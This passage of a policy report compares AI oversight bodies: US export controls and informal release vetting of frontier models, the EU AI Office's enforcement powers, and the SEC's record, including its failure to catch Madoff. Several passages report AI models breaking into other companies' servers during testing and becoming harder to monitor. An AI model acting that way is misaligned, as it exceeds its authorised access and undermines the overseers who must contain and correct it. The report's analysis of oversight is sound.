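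Lawyers doubted that the letter was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that export law covers the transfer of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only answers, not the model. The department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The letter also applied a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia to every foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

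The department's best defence is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access that lets a foreign company copy the technology resembles a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this defence is unpersuasive because the same rules exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, which a determined engineer can also take apart and copy.

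A court had little chance to rule on whether the controls were legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed within hours. For a developer losing sales every day, repairing the product and negotiating was much quicker than litigation, so a weak legal basis hardly hindered the government in the short run. The deterrence condition in the first section assumed that a penalty has to survive an appeal before it hurts, but an order that takes effect at once hurts the developer before any appeal is heard.

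In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The June letter had given no details of the security concern. Anthropic's complaint is reasonable, although a company can easily favour a hypothetical statute over an order that has just shut its product down. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell what would prompt another letter.

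### Requests about who could use new models

OpenAI received a request rather than a letter. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the administration asked it to start with a small group. Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) described this as part of an unprecedented government vetting of AI products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The company released it the next day.

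In mid-July CNBC reported that the arrangement was becoming permanent. Its sources described a new programme, Gold Eagle, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's agreement before giving a partner early access to a new model. Until then each company had chosen its own partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treated the change as already in force. But Quartz (2026) also quoted a White House official who denied that the administration approved releases and said that all cooperation was voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

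The reports rest on anonymous sources, and the official had reason to play down the programme, since the June order had just disclaimed any licensing. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June and chose to wait, but it had watched the government remove a competitor's model from the market two weeks earlier and presumably did not want a similar letter. Companies can legally refuse a request from an official who can send such a letter, but few will treat the request as voluntary. The same probably applied in September, when the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers.

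Developers faced other pressures besides export control. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026 and effectively blacklisted it, and by May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies buy its models anyway. A company in that position needs the administration's goodwill. Developers also want federal support for new data centres, which face opposition in many towns. None of the reports describes an official threatening to withdraw such support if a company refused a request, so we can only infer how much these pressures mattered.

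Informal control is fast, needs no new law, and can adapt as the technology changes. If criminals could get a powerful hacking tool before hospitals and banks have repaired their systems, a two-week staged release is a modest precaution. But outsiders cannot check whether officials chose the partners for their importance to security or for their political connections, and a firm left off the list has no formal decision to challenge. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that choosing partners lets officials pick winners and losers. Stigler's theory is about companies steering the regulator, but with access lists, officials can also use companies' dependence on them for their own ends.

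Sacks criticised the practice from the opposite position. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that restricting the best American models departed from the strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation. His case looked stronger in July, when China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. Delaying an American model improves security less if attackers can get a Chinese model of similar ability.

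### A secret framework and a public accord

The voluntary framework might have replaced these improvisations with a known procedure. The administration finished it in early August, as an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, the administration presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they agreed to it.

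The public could not read what they had agreed to. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the document, and CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. The undisclosed parts include the threshold for a covered model and the list of trusted partners. Classifying the benchmark makes sense because its questions might teach attackers something and developers could train their models to do well on them. It is harder to see why the government needs to keep secret how long a review lasts, what happens after a bad result, and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

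The secrecy also affects competition. Only a handful of companies took part in discussing the framework, according to Fortune's source, and smaller developers complained. A company that does not know the threshold cannot plan a release around it. Stigler would expect large firms to be comfortable with this arrangement, whether or not they asked for it.

On 29 September Trump issued another executive order and signed an accord with the industry. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the order is a rebranding under which federal agencies are to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It has little to do with testing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president used the occasion to praise working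 with AI companies over regulating them.

The accord matters more. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company's main promises are to maintain "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against unintended access to systems. Such access was already a concern because OpenAI had confirmed over the summer that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then confirmed three break-ins by its own models.

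Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to watch over it. External audit adds oversight at any company that did not already have it, and a board that has received a bad report will find it harder to claim later that it did not know. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. In their account, the reports go to the company's own directors, with no mention of the center or any other agency, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. The accord allows that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, but Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, so the threat of legislation that is supposed to make companies keep voluntary promises was not very strong.

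### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December 2026 the government reportedly made a new kind of request, asking companies to pause a line of research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times story that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and had told the government before the public.

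The companies publicly accepted the secrecy but not the halt. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help others develop new attacks. They did not name the affected algorithms or announce a pause, though they may have agreed to more in private.

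Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request. Under the June order, the NSA formally decides which models are covered, but that gives it no say over what a company studies. It has more influence informally, because it advises the officials who can restrict a model and few companies would want to publish an attack after the agency had warned them against it. But the companies had good reasons of their own to keep the details secret, so their caution is weak evidence of the agency's influence. Agreeing to the pause would be better evidence, because they would have had to give something up.

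### The bill to write the center into law

On 25 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a basis in statute. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could appropriate less.

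Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He proposed one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both because the right numbers were not yet clear. The committee's chairman also favored more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's progress. Doubling the 2026 budget would help a small office, but it would probably not let the center examine every important model within 30 days, especially if it has to compete with AI companies for staff.

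As Roll Call describes it, the bill concerns the center's existence, name, funding and hiring, and adds no power over companies. Developers could still refuse to submit a model, and the center could not fine them or stop a release. Separate proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, address the question of a federal regulator. Obernolte's bill would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to change the center's name and duties by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. It would not have prevented the June 2026 letter, because the export-control power belongs to another part of the department, which could still act without asking the center for its test results.

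## The EU AI Office and its power to fine

The European Union's AI Office does the work of an AI safety institute and also enforces a law against the companies it studies. It belongs to the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order a model off the market and fine the company. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. By early December the Commission was known to have used only its power to demand documents.

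Most of the powers formally belong to the Commission. The office's staff investigate and test, but the Commission, which is led by politicians whom national governments nominate, decides whether to impose a fine. Even so, the testers are closer to enforcement than their counterparts in Seoul or Washington.

### The duties and the code of practice

The AI Act covers many uses of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, but the office's strongest powers concern the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These rules have applied since August 2025, though models already on sale before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

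Developers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones, have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act as passed in 2024 presumed systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so at least one duty begins before release.

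The act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

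The Commission can fine a company for breaking the act but not for breaking the code itself. However, it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. That probably favours companies that signed and tried to comply, and it gives others some reason to sign. The code is therefore voluntary but indirectly backed by fines, while the White House accord of September 2026 had no penalty behind it.

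### From an alert to a fine

The act arranges the Commission's powers roughly in the order in which it would use them:

| Step | When the act allows it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | The experts suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None |
| Request for documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the panel asks with good reason | More than 30 companies |
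| Evaluation of a model | The information is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | None |
| Demand to fix, restrict or withdraw a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Fine | The company broke the rules or obstructed an earlier step, intentionally or negligently | None |

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). A simple majority of the panel can send the office an alert, and a third of the members can authorise a request for information (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under *Article 90*, the office may respond to an alert by using its other powers, but it doesn't have to. It can also act without an alert.

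Article 91 requires developers to supply the information the Commission requests, and the Commission can fine those that ignore a request or give a misleading answer.

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model only on the two grounds in the table, and only after consulting a board of national representatives. The office therefore has no general right to test every new model, and the act does not require developers to submit models for approval before launch. When one of the grounds exists, the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow the office to ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The office can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing.

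The next step resembles the corrective order described earlier. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, but the Commission would struggle to persuade a court that withdrawing a model was proportionate if it hadn't tested the model first. The AI Office therefore needs technical expertise partly for legal reasons, since it can't properly use its power over systemic risks without a convincing evaluation.

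The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. This resembles the bargain Anthropic reached with the US government in June, except that the commitments to the Commission would be enforceable.

The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the developer must appear at first sight to have broken the act. This is the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a release. Its legal basis looks uncertain, because the act's articles on evaluations and fines don't mention interim measures and authorise the Commission to write only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. If the Commission blocked a launch, the company could plausibly argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature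 had not granted.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. South Korea's maximum is about $20,000. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

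A company can challenge any Commission decision under the act before the EU's courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* records. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the possibility of an increase gives companies a small reason not to appeal automatically. Litigation can also take years, which is a larger problem. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the litigation over that fine ended in 2024 with a victory for Intel. An AI case could be much shorter and still outlast the model in dispute. However, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend an order to withdraw a model.

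A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the act in 2026 but did not change these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The omnibus also banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's online edition of the act marks every change the omnibus made and shows none in the articles on information, evaluations, corrective measures or fines.

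### The first four months of enforcement

The office had spent the year before August 2026 talking with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes such "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, describes its approach in that period as very cooperative.

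When Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in spring 2026, the AI Office's powers had not yet taken effect, and the EU had no right to see the model. The Decoder reported that talks with OpenAI about access were under way, while cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. Anthropic did offer the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that such access would "become mandatory" where necessary from August.

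The first serious case came shortly before that date, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their models. It is unclear how well the EU was informed. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that Europe had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. But Foo reported in the Reuters story *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not pass the news on to parliament.

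On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These matter because an employee may know about a near miss that a questionnaire would not reveal.

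The inquiry narrowed in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the office judged them insufficient before it sent its requests. This is the best evidence so far of what the powers add. An advisory institute that receives insufficient documents can only ask again, whereas the office could ask again and fine the companies for false answers.

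The Commission contacted the two companies again in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. "Investigation" may be slightly too strong a word, because the Commission can send such requests without opening the formal proceedings that lead to a fine, and it had not announced any such proceedings.

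Some campaigners thought the office was moving too slowly. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. The criticism of the pace seems a little early, since a regulator that fined a company within four months would probably lose in court. The point about checking is stronger, because after four months of requests the companies had supplied more documents but the office was not known to have tested any model. Deterrence depends partly on companies expecting the office to find what they leave out, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it would.

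### A model that escapes before anyone sells it

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the act covers internal testing, a legal question that has little to do with safety. The models broke out during tests, and the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority.

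The Commission can answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into another company's servers has certainly reached the real world, though its developer never meant to test it there. The duty to notify the Commission during development also suggests that the legislature did not intend to ignore everything before launch. A developer would reply that notification is a specific duty, and that a general duty to contain models in the laboratory would need clearer wording. Neither argument is obviously right, and the EU's courts have not ruled on the question.

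If the lawyers are correct, the act has the same weakness as the British amendment of October 2026, because its compulsory powers would begin at roughly the stage where the year's most worrying incidents ended. The Commission could still demand the records of an escape during testing if the developer later sold the model in Europe, since the developer would then have to assess the model's systemic risks and the escape would be relevant to that assessment. It could not do so for a model that the company kept for internal use, or offered only to American organisations as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

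### Staff, pay and outside testers

Agence Europe reported in spring 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. The counts may differ in what they include. By either count, the EU has fewer than half as many people for this work as the British institute, which has no law to enforce. Besides testing models, the European staff have to read the answers from over 30 companies and prepare decisions that will survive in court.

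Pay probably makes recruitment harder, because the Commission's fixed salary scales, which apply across the EU's civil service, leave it little freedom to outbid an AI company for a researcher. The office may examine a model only when it has legal grounds, so it also cannot promise recruits the regular work on unreleased models that probably helps the British institute attract staff.

The AI Office has sought outside help. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that Professor Abate of Oxford's computer science department had joined as lead scientific adviser on testing and evaluation. The scientific panel adds 60 more experts, though most have academic jobs and can't substitute for a full-time team. The Commission has also invited contractors to bid for technical assistance work on AI safety, including one part on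 evaluating AI agents.

Outside testers may have conflicts of interest, which the July rules try to manage. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners or staff with any developer or has financial ties to one, and must look at contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have often gained it by working with developers. The Commission would exclude many of them if it read the rules strictly, while a loose reading would give the developer grounds for a legal challenge.

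### Pressure from Washington

Most of the frontier companies the office regulates are American, and the US government has made its opposition fairly clear. Since June 2025, the US center's job has included resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the Commission had failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI, and was trying again after his party lost both houses of Congress in November. Virkkunen was also raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

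None of this shows that American pressure has changed an enforcement decision. The office sent its requests to American companies anyway, and pressed two of the largest a second time. But the Commission, which would sign any fine against OpenAI, also negotiates with Washington on trade and AI, and it could be tempted to delay a case while talks are going well. Such a delay would be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the companies had arranged it. A more independent agency would be less tempted to delay, but it would also have less political backing if the White House objected.

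The law would at least make a repeat of the British episode more expensive for the company. If the Commission had formally requested access to evaluate a model under Article 92, it could fine a company that withheld the model at the White House's request, though a binding American order might still prevail.

### Delayed releases

Strict rules may also lead developers to sell their models later in Europe, or not at all. Smith cited figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. These figures are relevant but do not settle whether strict rules have this effect.

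If the EU's figure without the AI Act would have matched that of Britain, which has no equivalent law, the act accounts for at most four of the 11 percentage points. Those four points could also have other causes, such as the EU's competition rules for large platforms or the work of preparing a product for more languages.

The British figure is an imperfect baseline, however. Britain kept a version of the EU's data protection law after it left, which could delay launches in both places. Some companies may also plan a single European launch and hold back the British release because of EU rules. The gap between the two figures would then understate the act's effect. Release dates alone can't separate these explanations. It would help to know why companies said they delayed each launch, and whether the EU's share rose after August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, or after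 August 2026, when the Commission could first impose a fine.

Every release also counts equally in the percentages, though a two-week wait for a minor image generator matters much less than losing a frontier model that European hospitals and banks need to find flaws in their own software. Some delay may serve the law's purpose, if a developer uses the time to finish a risk assessment it would otherwise have skipped.

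## The Securities and Exchange Commission

By December 2026, the EU's AI Office had been able to impose fines for four months. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale and trading of shares and bonds, opened in 1934 and has had most of the powers on the ladder for decades. It still missed one of the largest frauds in history, even though it had all the legal powers it needed to detect the fraud at the time.

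### Disclosure, examinations and penalties

US law lets almost any company sell shares to the public, provided it tells investors the truth. The company must publish audited accounts and describe its business and main risks, first when it offers the shares and then at regular intervals. SEC staff can question these documents before the first sale, but they check whether the description is complete, not whether the shares are a good investment. A comparable AI law would make developers publish their safety tests and punish them for lying, but would let them release a dangerous model if they described the danger accurately.

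Disclosure protects investors because they can read about a risk and decide not to invest. It does much less for people who never chose the product. For example, a hospital that suffers a cyberattack planned with an AI model gains little from the developer's published warning.

Brokers and investment advisers handle other people's money, so the SEC supervises them more closely, and its examiners can inspect their records without suspecting a breach. When staff suspect one, they usually start with informal questions and then open a formal investigation, in which they can issue subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents and testimony. They may drop the matter, bring charges before a judge inside the agency, or sue in a federal court. The SEC can't imprison anyone, but it can refer serious cases to the Justice Department.

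A company that loses may have to hand back its profit from the breach, which lawyers call disgorgement, and pay a civil penalty as well. Disgorgement alone can't deter a company that cares only about money, because at worst the company ends up where it started. Suppose that with probability *p* it must return its gain *G* and pay a penalty *P*. The breach is unprofitable only if

*p* × (*G* + *P*) > *G*

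which means that the penalty has to be larger than *G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is 0.2, as in the earlier example of a developer that skips a safety test, the penalty must be more than four times the gain.

Most SEC cases end in a settlement, which saves both sides years of litigation. The size of the settlement depends on what each side expects to happen in court, so a ruling that makes the SEC's cases harder to win also reduces what it can get from companies that settle.

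### Cases and money in fiscal 2025 and 2026

The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) puts the drop from the previous year at 22%. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, call the total the lowest in at least 20 years. It fell further to 348 in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026).

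| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
| Total money ordered | $17.9 billion | $1.095 billion |
| Disgorgement and interest | About $1.4 billion, after exclusions | $752 million |
| Civil penalties | About $1.3 billion, after exclusions | $343 million |
| Money returned to investors | $262 million | $731 million |

The 2025 total was a record, but $14.9 billion of it came from one judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026) gives the amounts without that judgment or sums already satisfied by other proceedings. By those figures, penalties fell by roughly three-quarters from the previous year, though the two years may not be exactly comparable.

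The fall coincided with a change of president. A study by Cornerstone Research and NYU Stern found that 93% of the fiscal 2025 actions against public companies came before the SEC's leadership changed. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* (2026) counted only five such actions in the first half of fiscal 2026, the fewest in at least 16 years.

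The SEC's explanation, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), is that its previous leadership rushed to bring cases before the inauguration and pursued novel legal theories. The agency pointed to 95 cases over poor record-keeping, which brought $2.3 billion in penalties. The new leadership says that it is concentrating on fraud and that fraud cases often take two years or more. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) adds two ordinary causes, a government shutdown of about six weeks and the enforcement director's resignation after half a year.

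If the SEC is right about how long fraud cases take, enforcement numbers should recover by about fiscal 2028. Fewer cases could also mean better-chosen ones, and the SEC has begun to publish how many matters it closes without action (1,095 in fiscal 2025). But companies are deciding now whether to risk a breach, and many have probably noticed that enforcement fell sharply without any change in the law. A regulator's leaders decide how much of its statutory power to use.

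### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a respected share-trading firm in New York and also managed money for wealthy clients, charities and pension funds. He told them he was buying shares and options, but in December 2008 he confessed to running a Ponzi scheme. Prosecutors estimated the clients' losses at $50 billion or more.

The office of the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out why the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), presented to the Senate, reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The agency had opened three examinations and two investigations related to his money management, but its staff never properly checked whether he was trading at all.

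The complaints were specific. The 1992 complaint concerned an associate of Madoff's who offered "100%" safe investments, all placed through Madoff. The analyst Harry Markopolos sent versions of another complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". A hedge fund manager told the SEC in 2003 that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns. In 2004, examiners found emails in which another firm's employees worked out that the options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed. An anonymous investor wrote to the SEC in 2005, and a "concerned citizen" wrote in 2006 and 2008.

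Kotz's outside experts said the most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. SEC staff came close to doing this several times:

| Inquiry | Independent source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, 1992 | The Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for share ownership | Got its records from Madoff instead of from the company |
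| First of two examinations in 2004 and 2005 | NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
| Second of those examinations | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity for the period; a manager neither followed this up nor told the examiners |
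| Investigation opened in 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on a certain date, and stopped there |
| The same investigation | European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

According to Kotz, either NASD's trading data or proper follow-up in the 2006 investigation would have exposed the fraud. The SEC could have demanded the records of any American broker or adviser involved, so a lack of legal power doesn't explain the failure.

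Inexperience explains much of the SEC's failure to catch Madoff. The two teams that examined his firm in 2004 and 2005 looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders, and hardly considered whether the trades existed. They worked in different offices, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. The investigators of 2006 spent most of their time on whether he should register as an adviser. They caught him in lies but accepted his explanations. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Kotz as saying, "Just being a smart person who is a generalist is insufficient."

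More money might not have helped. At the hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby argued that the SEC did not know how to use the information and resources it already had. The decisions of several private firms support his point. They had no power to demand information, but they looked at the same warning signs and chose not to invest. The six complaints look more obvious in hindsight than they did among all the other tips the SEC received. But a letter to NASD would have wasted little effort even if Madoff had turned out to be honest.

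The examinations also did some harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him and found nothing, which reassured some of them. An AI safety institute could give a developer the same false credibility after a weak test, particularly if it had compulsory access and the public assumed it had seen everything. The UK institute's policy of not passing or failing models only partly prevents this, since a company can still advertise that the government tested its product.

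Kotz found no evidence that money, personal connections or senior officials had influenced the staff. He also cleared an SEC official's relationship with Madoff's niece, whom the official later married. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the staff's failure was incompetence rather than capture, and stricter ethics rules would not have prevented it.

### Do lawyers go easy on future employers?

SEC lawyers can earn far more at private firms that defend companies against the SEC. One theory is that this makes them lenient, because they want to please possible employers. Another is that it makes them tougher, because law firms will pay most for lawyers who have shown they can win large cases.

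deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, tested both theories on 336 SEC lawyers who handled 284 civil suits over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. It did not use the share of cases won, because 93% of them settled and a settlement can reflect either weakness or strength.

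SEC lawyers who later joined law firms collected more money than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ in how often there was a criminal case or a charge against the chief executive. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. They were tougher on all three measures, even though they should have been the most tempted to be lenient. A 2014 draft of the study, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, reports that if a lawyer's future employer had defended one more case in the sample, damages were 28% higher, a criminal case was 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely.

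Better lawyers may simply win bigger cases and get better job offers. The result held after the study controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving, though these are rough measures of talent. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) examines how well the study measured incentives and oversight, which matters because the job a lawyer eventually took is an imperfect guide to the one they hoped for during the case.

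There were two exceptions. Among lawyers who later joined the specialist firms, those at the Washington headquarters were less tough in criminal cases, perhaps because contacts are worth more there. Damages were also lower when the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers, which suggests that influence may work through old colleagues as well as future employers. In both situations, the other two measures showed no such effect.

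The study covers only suits the SEC filed, so it can't detect a lawyer who does a favour by never bringing one. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining heavily publicised scandals, which the SEC would find hard to ignore. They found no extra leniency in those cases, but acknowledged that this evidence is indirect.

According to International Business Times, *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) examined more than 7,300 cases between 1996 and 2006 in which companies corrected their published accounts, which often prompts SEC action. Companies with long-standing political connections, through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement and paid smaller penalties when they did. Contributions had more effect when they went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, and lobbyists who had worked at the SEC were more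 effective.

Connected companies could differ in other ways, such as having better lawyers or making more innocent mistakes, so the correlation doesn't prove that influence caused the leniency. But the pattern among politicians is harder to explain that way, because an honest company has no particular reason to donate to the members of Congress with the most influence over the SEC.

The two studies are compatible, because the trial lawyers may have fought hard in the cases they were given while political pressure reduced the number of cases against well-connected companies. If so, a ban on trial lawyers joining defence firms would leave most of the problem unsolved and make good lawyers harder to recruit. The same applies to AI testers, although their labour market is much narrower. A lawyer who leaves the SEC can choose among hundreds of firms, while a specialist in frontier models may have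 only a handful of possible employers, all companies whose models the institute tests.

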